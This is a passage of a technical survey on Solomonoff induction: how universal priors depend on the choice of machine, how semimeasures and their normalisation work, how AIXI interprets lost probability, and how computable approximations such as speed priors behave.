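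Sterkenburg attributes the difference to the order in which we choose the machines and the data. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, a difference of 100 bits becomes trivial, amounting to only 0.0001 bits per symbol over a million symbols. If we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity can be any size. The actual world is one fixed history, so the theorem places no limit on how much its prior probability depends on the machine.

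Sterkenburg wrote in 2016 that any two universal priors are asymptotically equivalent, but his 2018 thesis corrects this. Suppose one prior gives a weight of 0.9 to one computable sequence, and another prior gives 0.9 to a different one. Along the first sequence, the first prior always assigns the whole record a probability of at least 0.9, while the second assigns it at most 0.1 once the two sequences have diverged. These probabilities never converge, although the two priors' predictions of the next symbol do.

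Sterkenburg proved that for every universal machine there are a second machine and an infinite sequence on which even the two machines' predictions fail to converge. His proof uses the random-looking sequence on which Hutter and Muchnik's priors fail. Someone sure that a computable law generates the data can ignore such sequences, since their total probability is zero, but can't claim that the machines' predictions will converge on every sequence.

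Carnap's later methods of induction do have that stronger property. They include a number λ, which sets how many observations the reasoner's initial opinion counts for. Suppose two people start by giving a 1 an even chance, one with λ = 2 and the other with λ = 20. After 700 ones in 1,000 trials, they put the chance of another at 70.0 and 69.6 per cent, and the gap shrinks on every possible sequence. The methods agree because they use only how often each symbol occurs, so they cannot use the alternation in 010101… to predict the next symbol.

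Agents with different universal priors may never agree, even in the long run, if they act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter show that some of these priors keep an agent from ever collecting the observations that would correct its beliefs.

### Looking for a privileged machine

We can't settle the choice of machine by picking the smallest universal one, because comparing machines' sizes requires a language for describing them, and the answer depends on that language. Every machine can imitate itself with a translator of zero bits, so each is the smallest by its own measure, including Müller's machine with its million coin tosses built in.

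Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers a more careful version that accepts a machine only if it has a short translator on some reference machine, and perhaps also requires a short translator in the other direction. If either Müller's machine or an ordinary one is the reference, the two-way test excludes the other. Leike concludes that the requirement only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a reference machine.

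The differences between real languages are also large. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and Xu reports that programmers have written it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The longest program is 720 bits longer than the shortest. If a rival hypothesis had the same length in both languages, switching languages would change the odds by a factor of more than 10<sup>216</sup>.

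Another proposal is to use a language natural to physics, in which the known laws are short. Müller's example of a box of gas shows that this doesn't fully determine the language. To define the complexity of the gas's exact state, we must encode it as a string, and we can list the positions or the velocities first, in many different number formats. A program can convert any encoding into any other, and physics doesn't determine which is correct. These conversion programs may be short, but the argument applies equally to encodings that need long ones.

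A language that makes the known laws short already contains evidence, because we learned those laws from past observations. A reasoner who builds them into his language and then updates on the same observations counts the evidence twice. In an extreme case, he would toss the coin a million times, adopt Müller's machine afterwards, and become almost certain that the tosses had been bound to come out as they did. To avoid this, he must either choose the language before he looks at the data or treat the data that shaped it as already used.

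The languages people find natural have the same problem, since human concepts developed in this world and probably suit it, which is a reason to expect them to work well here. But as Sterkenburg observes, an argument for a natural machine looks like an argument for a particular set of assumptions about the data, and the universal prior was meant to avoid needing such assumptions.

We could also measure description length relative to a predictor instead of a machine. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves an invariance theorem for such lengths, but the lengths given by two suitable predictors can still differ by up to an additive constant.

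### Averaging over all machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all universal machines. He gave less weight to unnatural ones, which he thought were hard to imitate. The machine with s built in behaves like the ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine must read about a million particular bits before it behaves like the one with s.

He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any one of them, which receives coin tosses as input. After each bit, the machine behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that one if it is universal. If, in the long run, the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine regardless of where it started, those shares would be natural weights.

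Müller shows that no such shares exist by constructing an endless chain of universal machines M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>3</sub> and so on. Machine M<sub>i</sub> reads i bits and turns into M<sub>i+1</sub> unless all the bits are 0, in which case it turns into a standard universal machine. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 per cent. A walk that stays in the chain never returns to a machine it has left, so the long-run share of every machine is zero.

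Some smaller families of machines do have stable shares. In one, every machine resets to the same universal machine whenever a certain code word appears in the input, but somebody has to choose the code word and the universal machine. Müller also proves that no such family is unique. If we rename everything the machines print, using any computable rule that gives each string exactly one new name, the resulting family also has stable shares, but it gives the probabilities to different strings.

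Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on machines must fail. He proves this only for his own construction, but the reasoning is general. A rule that treated all computable renamings alike would have to give every string the same probability, and infinitely many strings can't all have the same positive probability. Any rule that prefers some strings must therefore use information about what the strings stand for, which the theory of computation doesn't supply.

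Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, asks what happens if we average over machines anyway, with weights of our own choosing. These weights form a hyperprior, a prior over priors. Young proves that the resulting averages are exactly the universal priors of single machines. The reasoner must now choose a hyperprior instead of a machine. If the reasoner gives Müller's machine half the weight, the string of a million tosses still has a probability of more than one quarter.

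The choice of other machines in the average also doesn't matter, provided that every universal machine has some weight and a program can approximate the weights from below. A weaker machine can be a poor predictor on its own. One that copies its input can print any string, but it gives a row of n zeros a probability of only 2<sup>−n</sup>. A machine that always prints zeros gives that row a probability of one, so the copier does not dominate it. Young shows that adding such machines to the average leaves the class of priors unchanged. He infers that arbitrary averaging won't find a natural subclass of machines, if one exists.

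The hyperprior is more useful when the data consist of many separate sequences from one source, which is Young's idealised picture of machine learning. If the source has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the average loses at most 100 bits more than the source over the whole collection, or 0.1 bits per sequence if there are a thousand. The data then correct a poor initial choice of machine. A reasoner who weighs whole worlds has only one history to learn from, so he gets no such correction.

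### Accepting the choice as subjective

Solomonoff wrote in 2009 that he had long regarded the prior's dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and had looked for an objective choice of machine. He eventually accepted the choice as a way to put in prior information. This fits Wood and colleagues' result that choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights over computable laws. On this view, the universal prior is a family of subjective priors, none of which excludes any computable law.

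Some conclusions stay the same when the language changes. Suppose one world's program is 300 bits shorter than another's on a given machine, and the translators to and from a second machine are 100 bits each. Moving to the second machine can lengthen the shorter program by at most 100 bits and shorten the longer one by at most 100, so the difference is still at least 100 bits. A difference of 30 bits could be reversed. A reasoner can therefore compare worlds in several languages that he considers reasonable, and rely only on differences larger than the combined length of the translators between them.

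Michael Timothy Bennett thinks program length should be abandoned altogether. In *The Wrong Razor* (2026) he shows that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them nonzero weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior in some prefix-free code. His argument uses the Kraft inequality, by which a prefix-free code with given lengths exists exactly when the weights 2<sup>−length</sup> sum to at most one (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026).

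Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three theories, giving the highest to the most convoluted. The ideal code lengths are −log<sub>2</sub> of these probabilities, about 0.5, 2.3 and 3.3 bits. Rounded up, they are 1, 3 and 4 bits, and the codes 0, 100 and 1010 have these lengths. The most convoluted theory has the shortest code, so it counts as the simplest in this code. The simplicity weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, each more than half the original probability.

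Bennett would replace shortness with "weakness", the number of further commitments that remain compatible with behaving correctly. Bennett (2023) had already argued that the weakest hypothesis generalises best. For example, if two policies fit everything so far and four new demands are equally likely, a policy that can meet three of them is a better choice than one that can meet only the fourth. Renaming the demands doesn't change which policy is better.

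Bennett's result about codes sharpens Sterkenburg's point that any predictor favours what is simple in some language. But his alternative also has to assume something, that the unseen demands are interchangeable. If we divide the fourth demand into ten finer ones and treat all thirteen as equally likely, the second policy can meet ten of them and the first only three. Bennett settles what to count by fixing the agent's body and situation. That may be reasonable for an agent with a definite job, but it is little help to someone comparing universes.

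The philosopher Sven Neth makes a different argument against those who still call the prior objective. Defenders answer objections to the choice of machine by saying that universal priors converge, and they answer the objection that no program can compute a universal prior by saying that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies undermine each other, because computable approximations need not converge. Sterkenburg endorses the argument's main observation.

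For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence on which it never does better than guessing. At each step, a program works out which symbol the predictor gives a probability of one half or less, and writes that symbol down. A second predictor could give half its initial weight to this sequence and half to the first predictor. After 20 symbols, it would give each next symbol a probability of at least 99.9999 per cent, while the first predictor would still give it no more than 50 per cent. The two will disagree for ever on this sequence, yet both can count as approximations of a universal prior. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, we can design a universal machine and a time limit that make the method such an approximation.

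A defender might answer that his real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them, but it is hard to say what would make this true of a person or device that can only act on computable numbers. He could instead accept only approximations that treat the same sequences as possible. Those would converge, but they would all have to rule out some computable sequence in advance.

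Despite this dilemma, if two approximations both give some weight to the true law, their predictions will converge, with probability one, on the data it generates. But each approximation must leave out some computable worlds, and the choice of language helps determine which worlds a reasoner with a finite computer could never come to believe in.

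## Making the weights add up to one

After choosing a language, a reasoner must turn program lengths into probabilities that sum to one. Equal weights can't sum to one over infinitely many programs. Weights that halve with each extra bit can, but only if the programs form a prefix-free code. Even then, part of the total is lost because some programs stop printing.

### Why long programs must get little weight

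If infinitely many programs all get the same positive weight, the total exceeds one, so the only equal weight left is zero. Some theories of probability allow this by dropping the rule that the probability of an infinite collection is the sum of its members' probabilities. But Bayes's rule updates each weight by multiplying it, so a program that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

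We could also give equal weights to all programs of up to n bits and then let n grow. Of all the strings with at most 200 bits, only about one in 2<sup>100</sup> has 100 bits or fewer, so raising the limit from 100 to 200 takes almost all the weight away from the shorter programs. As the limit rises further, the share of any particular program tends to zero. (The same obstacle faces anyone who wants to treat infinitely many observers as equally likely.)

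The weights must therefore be unequal, and the requirement that they add up to one is enough on its own to give a weak form of Occam's razor. Only finitely many programs can have a probability above any given positive threshold, so beyond some length every program falls below it. The razor is weak because a reasoner can still give half the total weight to a single program a million bits long.

Halving the weight for each extra bit isn't enough to make the sum finite. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, each with weight 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the weights at each length add up to one. The weights of all strings of one to ten bits add up to ten, and the sum grows without limit as longer strings are included.

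A prefix-free code solves the problem by excluding most strings. The Kraft inequality states that the weights 2<sup>−length</sup> in any such code sum to at most one. To see why, we can assign each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that program. The program 10 gets the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, and any n-bit program gets an interval of length 2<sup>−n</sup>. Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other. In a prefix-free code none overlap, so their total length can't exceed one.

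The intervals also show which combinations of program lengths are possible. Suppose we want three programs of two bits and two of three bits. The weights sum to 3/4 + 2/8 = 1, and laying the intervals end to end gives the codes 00, 01, 10, 110 and 111. No prefix-free code has lengths of one, two, two and three bits, because the weights would sum to 9/8.

Making programs prefix-free makes them longer. One method is to write every bit twice and finish with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. A program of 1,000 bits then takes 2,002. A shorter encoding doubles only the bits of the program's length, adds 01, and then gives the program itself. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so the doubled length takes 22 bits and the whole program 1,022. The extra 22 bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of about four million.

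### Programs that stop printing

In the three-world example, A printed zeros, B alternated, C was a fair coin, and the code 111 was unused. Now let 111 run a program D that prints 01 and stops. The four weights, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, sum to one.

After the record 01, B still has a weight of 1/4, C has 1/32 and D has 1/8, for a total of 13/32. B prints 0 next, C prints 0 or 1 with equal chances, and D prints nothing. The prior gives 0 a share of 17/26 and 1 a share of 1/26. The other 8/26, about 31 per cent, is lost probability, which makes the prior a semimeasure. The philosopher Douglas Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013), points out that a universal machine loses probability after every string, because some program prints exactly that string and then halts.

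D clearly stops, but other cases are harder to judge. Imagine a program that prints 01, then searches for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) and prints another bit only if it finds one. To know whether it will print again, we would have to know whether such a number exists. A test that worked for all programs would solve Turing's halting problem, so no such test exists. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make the same point about laws in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. No algorithm can pick out the programs that compute proper probability measures, so anyone who approximates the prior has to include the defective ones.

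A computable probability measure would lose no probability, but it couldn't dominate every other computable measure. Sterkenburg proves this in his thesis using the Kraft inequality. We can illustrate the proof with the strings 1, 01, 001 and so on, which differ in where the first 1 appears. None is the beginning of another, so the probabilities that a measure gives them sum to at most one and must tend to zero. If the measure is computable, a program can search the list for a string with a probability below 1/2, then a later one below 1/4 × 1/2, then one below 1/8 × 1/3, and so on. A second computable measure can give these selected strings probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It gives the nth selected string more than n times the probability that the first measure does, so the ratio is unbounded and the first measure does not dominate the second.

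Asking only for a probability measure that a program can approximate from below doesn't help either, because any such measure is computable. In a proper measure, once the estimate for 0 has risen to 0.9, the probability of 1 can be at most 0.1, so lower limits for some strings give upper limits for the others. A prior that dominates every computable measure and can be approximated from below must therefore have probabilities that add up to less than one. Sterkenburg sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity of this kind and is wary of attempts to find a deeper meaning in them.

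### Solomonoff's repair and its rivals

Solomonoff restored the lost probability one symbol at a time. His normalised prior M′ gives the empty string a probability of one, and then

M′(x0) = M′(x) × M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

with the same rule for x1. In *The probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution* (2008), he described this as a procedure. We feed random bits to the machine until its output matches the record, and continue until it prints another 0 or 1. The relative probabilities of the two outcomes give the prediction, and runs that never print another bit do not count. After 01 in the example, the odds are 17 to 1 for a 0, so its probability is 17/18, as it was before D arrived.

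Another repair is to delete every program that eventually stops and divide the remaining weights by their total. In the example, we delete D and divide by 7/8. The prediction after 01 is again 17/18, but other probabilities differ.

| Probability that | No repair | Solomonoff's repair | D deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first bit is 0 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 13/14 |
| a 1 follows 0 | 13/30 | 13/30 | 9/26 |
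| a 0 follows 01 | 17/26 | 17/18 | 17/18 |
| the stream begins 010 | 17/64 (0.27) | 221/576 (0.38) | 17/56 (0.30) |

Under Solomonoff's repair, D raises the probability of 01, and its share then goes to B and C, the worlds that agree with D up to that point. A gets none of it. Deleting D at the start instead raises the weights of A, B and C by the same factor.

The right repair depends on what the reasoner knows. If he is certain from the start that the stream will never end, Bayes's rule requires him to delete D. Solomonoff's rule suits someone who learns, just before each bit, only that one more bit is coming.

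Wyeth's *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* also mentions normalising each law separately before averaging. This can greatly change even the prediction for the next bit. Suppose the stream so far is ten zeros, and two laws started with equal weight. Law E prints a 0 with probability one half at each step and otherwise stops for good, while law F is a fair coin.

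- E is certain to stop eventually, so a reasoner who deletes programs that stop keeps only the fair coin. The chance of another 0 is 1/2.
- Under Solomonoff's rule, E and F remain equally likely. Between them they give 0 twice the probability of 1, so the chance is 2/3, and it stays at 2/3 however many zeros appear.
- Normalising E separately turns it into the law "always 0", which the ten zeros favour over the coin by 1,024 to 1. The chance is 99.95 per cent.

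Campbell objects to normalising partly because there is no compelling reason to choose between such methods. He also cites the logician Robert Solovay's result that every method of normalising changes the relative probabilities along some sequence by an unlimited factor.

The repairs also differ in how hard they are to approximate, as Leike and Hutter showed in detail in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). A program can approximate M(x) from below. The prediction M(x0)/M(x) is a ratio of two rising estimates, so a program can only produce guesses that converge to the right value but may move up or down on the way. Functions that can be approximated this way are called limit-computable. Solomonoff's normalised predictions are also limit-computable, so his repair makes predicting the next bit no harder in this sense. However, a program can no longer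 approximate the probabilities of whole strings from below. Campbell objects to this as well, and Neth notes it in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).

Deleting the programs that stop is computationally harder. Leike and Hutter prove that on some universal machines the resulting probabilities are not even limit-computable. Someone watching a program might guess after a long silence that it has stopped, then withdraw the guess when it prints again. If the program prints forever with longer and longer pauses, the guesses may never settle. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful, because otherwise no ordinary program can approach it. By that standard, deleting the programs that stop is useless on those machines, even though Bayes's rule requires it of anyone who is certain the stream is endless.

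Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts an uncomputable prior should use semimeasures. An average over all computable probability measures loses no probability and still converges to any computable law. And if we accept Solomonoff's normalised prior although it is only limit-computable, he sees no reason not to average over all limit-computable measures instead. The usual defence of M is that it can at least be approximated from below, but he replies that its predictions can't be.

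### When the choice of repair matters

Whether and how we repair the weights often matters little. When a computable probability measure generates the data, the lost probability tends to zero, because the prior's predictions converge to the measure's, which sum to one. In the example, one more bit after 01 eliminates D. Solomonoff's repair never lowers the probability of any string, so it keeps dominance and the bounds on losses. Comparisons between worlds stay the same too. After 01, B is eight times as likely as C with either repair or none.

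An exception appears in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which considers a stream where every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The even-numbered bits are easy to learn to predict, but Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply because the stream as a whole need not follow any computable law.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised prior's probability for the correct even-numbered bit tends to one. Without normalisation, this fails on some such streams. The probability of the wrong bit still tends to zero, so the shortfall is probability assigned to neither bit. The proof works by stopping each program at its first wrong bit. The stopped programs form a prefix-free set, so the Kraft inequality limits their total weight, which becomes negligible compared with the weight of the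 programs that continue correctly.

The result matters for tasks such as recognising handwritten characters, where a simple rule may connect each image to its label even if no simple process generates the images. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that other normalisations exist but call Solomonoff's the most attractive. Their result is the best argument for using it, but doesn't show whether a predictor using another normalisation would learn such patterns faster.

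### Lost probability as an ending

Campbell would rather not normalise. He proposes adding a third outcome to the predictions of 0 and 1, which is that there is no next symbol. After 01 in the example, the chance that the record is already complete would be 8/26. He borrows an illustration from the statistician Chris Wallace, in which a process examines the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight, prints data about each, and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should foresee that the data will end there. Campbell also argues that physics gives us reason to expect every real source to stop eventually, and that the unnormalised prior dominates computable laws that allow for stopping as well as those that don't.

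In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply this reading to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. An agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions, so they treat lost probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that an option's value is then the same as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

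Because this zero is fixed, adding the same amount to every reward can change what an agent chooses, which it normally wouldn't. Suppose that an agent can either continue for ten steps with a reward of 0.4 each or end the stream now. Continuing is worth 4 and ending is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −6, but ending is still worth 0 because there are no steps left to subtract from, so the agent now prefers to die. The agent would still choose to continue if death were an explicit state whose rewards shifted with the others, since ten steps of it would then be worth −10.

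Martin and colleagues also show that an agent that survives becomes more confident of its safety. Take two hypotheses that start at even odds, one on which the stream ends with probability 1/10 at each step and one on which it never ends. If the agent survives 50 steps, the odds are about 194 to 1 for the safe hypothesis, even if the risky one is true. Only about one agent in 194 would survive that long in the risky world, but all the survivors would be misled. The agent doesn't become more confident about risks it never takes. If it always keeps away from a cliff, it gets no evidence about whether jumping is fatal.

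Sterkenburg objects that this reading conflicts with the claim that makes the theory universal, that any prediction problem can be encoded as a sequence of bits. If so, the end of the universe can also be represented by bits rather than by an absence of bits. For example, we could write each data bit as a 1 followed by the bit, and write the end as 00 repeated forever. Some programs would still stop printing partway through this new sequence, so the prior would still lose probability even though the sequence can already represent an ending.

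Wyeth adds that the lost probability is concentrated after records that are simple to describe, most of which have nothing to do with anyone's destruction. Also, an agent that expects to be destroyed could predict blank observations from then on instead of an end to the stream.

### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose that when a program stops printing, it has only stopped making predictions. The lost probability then belongs to the possible continuations, but nothing determines how to divide it among them. On this reading, a semimeasure represents the set of all probability measures that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. This set is called its core. After 01 in the example, the 8/26 could go entirely to 1, entirely to 0, or partly to each. The chance of a 0 is therefore between 17/26 and 25/26, or 65 and 96 per cent, a range that includes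 Solomonoff's 17/18.

An option now has a range of values, so a reasoner needs a rule for choosing between ranges. Wyeth and Hutter study the cautious rule of judging each option by its lowest expected value under any measure in the core. The Choquet integral calculates this value. If rewards can be zero but never negative, it equals the value under the death reading, because the worst possible continuation is an endless run of zeros.

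The two readings can give different results when zero is not a possible reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the stream before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2<sup>−t</sup>. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

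| Treatment of lost probability | Value of always choosing the risky action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 4/3 | Risky |
| Solomonoff's normalisation | 2 | Risky |

If the stream ends in death, the agent gets no more reward. If only the prediction has run out, the agent still gets at least 1, the lowest possible reward, at every later step, so the risky action can't do worse than the safe one. After normalisation the stream never ends, and the risky action always gives a reward of 2.

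Judging by the worst case also avoids the odd effect of shifting the rewards. Every measure in the core describes an endless stream, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of all options equally. If the utilities of endless histories are never negative and vary continuously, and a program can approximate them from below, then a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. Under the death reading, approximating the value from below can fail when some rewards are negative.

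Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. A reasoner could just as well judge options by the best case or by some point in between. Wyeth gives one technical reason to take the worst case seriously, though the same argument applies to the best case. If a program can work out which continuation of a simple record is worst, a short program can follow the record and then produce that continuation, so the prior already gives it substantial weight.

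The ignorance reading fits what happens in practice. Anyone who approximates the prior has to stop the calculation at some point, and some programs that would have printed their next bit with more time will not have done so by then. Their weight is missing from the prediction, like D's, and nobody would interpret that missing weight as the chance that the world is about to end.

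## Working with limited computation

No program can compute the universal prior exactly, which is a limit on the reasoner. The prior also assumes that a program can calculate the world's laws, and this could be false even if the reasoner had unlimited time.

### Worlds that no program captures

The assumption allows for chance, since "every toss is fair" is a computable law. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number falls outside the prior's list of laws, but this does little harm to its predictions. Laplace's rule is computable, and over n tosses it loses at most log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1) bits more than someone who knows the bias. If the rule takes 30 bits to program, the universal prior loses at most 50 bits more than that person over a million tosses.

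A harder case involves Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. A program can raise its estimate of Ω each time another program halts, and every digit of the estimate eventually stops changing, but nobody can compute when. Suppose a coin in some world follows the binary digits of Ω. The rule takes one sentence to state, and someone who knew the digits could predict every toss. But the digits pass every computable test of randomness, so the universal prior loses about one bit per toss forever, as it would with a fair coin.

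Schmidhuber wanted to include such worlds. He called a history describable if some program, possibly one that never halts, prints it and revises each symbol only finitely many times. He defined wider priors for machines that may revise their output. On the most permissive of these machines, however, no procedure can determine whether a program's output will settle, even if the procedure may change its answer finitely many times. The resulting prior isn't describable in his sense. He also admitted that the inhabitants of such a world might never be able to tell its patterns from noise.

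Physics uses real numbers, most of which are uncomputable, but Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, replies that physicists have only ever manipulated finite strings of symbols. This shows that computable theories have so far been enough to describe what people observe, but not that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

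Statisticians do have those restrictions, and Sterkenburg considers a weaker claim that relies on them. The claim is that the prior does about as well as any computable method, even if it can't succeed in every world. In the world that follows Ω, the prior fails, but no computable method beats guessing by more than a fixed number of bits. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way. He could not show that it would work, so he argued that it would work if any method did.

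Dominance supports the weaker claim, but only for total log loss. The prior may still fail to converge on a sequence where some computable predictor does. A simple average over all computable predictors has the same log-loss guarantee. But under the claim, only computable methods are usable, and neither the prior nor this average is computable.

### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam described the underlying difficulty in 1963, as an objection to Carnap's inductive logic. He required a universal method of prediction to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, but no method can do both. Sterkenburg's short version of the proof uses the same construction as the argument about computable approximations. If the method is computable, a program can keep writing whichever symbol the method gives the lower probability, or 1 in a tie, which produces a computable pattern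 that the method never detects.

Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n symbols. We can build a sequence that the rule predicts badly by writing 1 whenever this probability is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so we write 1. It rises to 2/3, so we write 0, and it returns to 1/2. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is easy to continue, yet the rule loses at least 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 symbols. We can add "the symbols alternate" to the method as a further hypothesis, but the same construction then produces a different sequence that the amended method also predicts badly.

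The average over all computable predictors detects every computable pattern, so it must fail the second requirement. Levin's semimeasures don't fully solve this problem. A program can approximate each of them from below, and the universal prior M is one of them, so M is no harder to compute than the semimeasures it dominates. But M's predictions lack this advantage and are only limit-computable.

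### Predictions that a program can only approach

Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. Suppose that a program could compute lower bounds that rise towards the predictions. We run it in parallel on the records 1, 11, 111 and so on, until its lower bound on the chance of another 1 exceeds one half for some record. This must happen, because M's predicted chance of another 1 approaches 1 as the run of 1s grows. We write down that record and add a 0. Then we search in the same way for a run of 1s to follow the 0, write that run and another 0, and repeat.

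The resulting sequence is computable, so the prior's predictions must converge on it. But the prior assigns a 1 a probability above one half before each of infinitely many 0s, which contradicts that convergence.

The proof relies on a lower limit that can't fall back below one half once it has risen above it, but real estimates of the predictions can. Suppose that the programs found so far to fit a record have a total weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> if they print 0 next and 2<sup>−22</sup> if they print 1, so a 0 has a probability of 80 per cent. Then a slow 17-bit program reproduces the record and prints a 1, and the probability of a 0 drops to 11 per cent. A year later, a 14-bit program reproduces the record but prints a 0, which raises the probability to 89 per cent. If a 10-bit program is still running, it could outweigh all the others by fourteen to one, and no general method can determine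 whether it will ever print anything more.

Leike and Hutter call such a procedure an anytime algorithm. The reasoner can stop it whenever he likes and get an answer. The answer will be close to the right one if the procedure has run long enough, but he can't compute how long is enough.

A reasoner who approximates the universal prior has to stop the approximation at some point to predict anything. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the approximation together make a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule determines when to stop, the reasoner has no procedure to follow. An oracle that solved the halting problem wouldn't help, because the argument would then apply to all methods that use the oracle.

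A defender can call the prior the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements. Sterkenburg answers that if both really are requirements, we should conclude that no universal method exists. He is right about methods that anyone can use.

### Cutting off length and running time

The most direct approximation puts a ceiling on both quantities that can grow without limit:

1. Choose a maximum program length of L bits and a maximum running time of T steps.
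2. Run every program within the length limit for T steps.
3. Keep the programs whose output reproduces the record and continues for at least one more symbol.
4. Add up their weights separately for each next symbol, and divide by the total.

With L = 30 and T = 1,000,000, this takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps, or twelve days at a billion steps per second. Each extra bit of length doubles the work, so raising L to 60 would take about 37 million years.

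As the limits grow, the results approach the universal prior. With any fixed limits, the method is computable, so it loses the guarantee that made the prior attractive. Sterkenburg adds that we can't tell from the theory which approximations do better in the short run, and that the advice to approximate the prior is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

Fixed limits on running time and program length can still give a definite, though narrower, guarantee. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a result that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. If the running time for n symbols is limited to a polynomial chosen in advance, and program length to a bound that grows with the logarithm of n, then a single polynomial-time predictor learns every source within those limits. With a time limit of n<sup>3</sup> steps, for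 example, it may fail on a source that needs n<sup>4</sup>.

If a reasoner weighs whole worlds, the limit on running time may exclude the actual one. Our universe might have a short program, but that program has to calculate everything that has happened so far, and the reasoner would have to run it on a computer that is only a tiny part of the universe. Schmidhuber cites an estimate that physics allows up to 10<sup>51</sup> operations per second in each kilogram of matter. If a program had to reproduce these operations one by one, a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> years to simulate one kilogram for one second.

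Unless there is a great shortcut for simulating our universe, any practical limit on computation gives a faithful simulation of it zero weight, and no evidence can raise that weight. The reasoner then has only rough models of the parts of the world he observes. These may predict well, as weather forecasts do without tracking molecules, but their weights no longer measure the probability that a particular world program is the true one.

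### The speed prior

A prior can penalize slow programs gradually without excluding any. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior based on how quickly a program can produce the data.

Schmidhuber's speed prior uses a procedure called FAST, adapted from a search method of Levin's. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of ℓ bits gets 2<sup>i−ℓ</sup> steps. In phase 10, for example, a two-bit program gets 256 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps first finishes in phase 30. Each phase takes about twice as long as the previous one, so Schmidhuber gives it half as much weight. Within a phase, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The outputs that FAST cannot compute within t steps therefore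 have a total prior probability of about 1/t.

We can also generate outputs with these probabilities by tossing a coin. We toss it until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, we allow the machine 2<sup>i</sup> steps. Whenever the machine needs another bit of program, we choose the bit by a coin toss and halve the allowance. The speed prior of a string is the probability that the output begins with that string.

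Filan and colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor, this gives a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps a weight of 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>/t. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and has less weight within each phase. They proposed a variant with weights of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>/t, in which doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit.

Suppose that two programs fit the record, one short and slow, the other longer and fast.

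| Prior | Weight of the slow program (20 bits, 2<sup>50</sup> steps) | Weight of the fast program (50 bits, 2<sup>10</sup> steps) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−50</sup> | A billion to 1 for the slow program |
| Cut-off at 2<sup>30</sup> steps | 0 | 2<sup>−50</sup> | Only the fast program remains |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2<sup>−90</sup> | 2<sup>−110</sup> | A million to 1 for the slow program |
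| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2<sup>−70</sup> | 2<sup>−60</sup> | 1,000 to 1 for the fast program |

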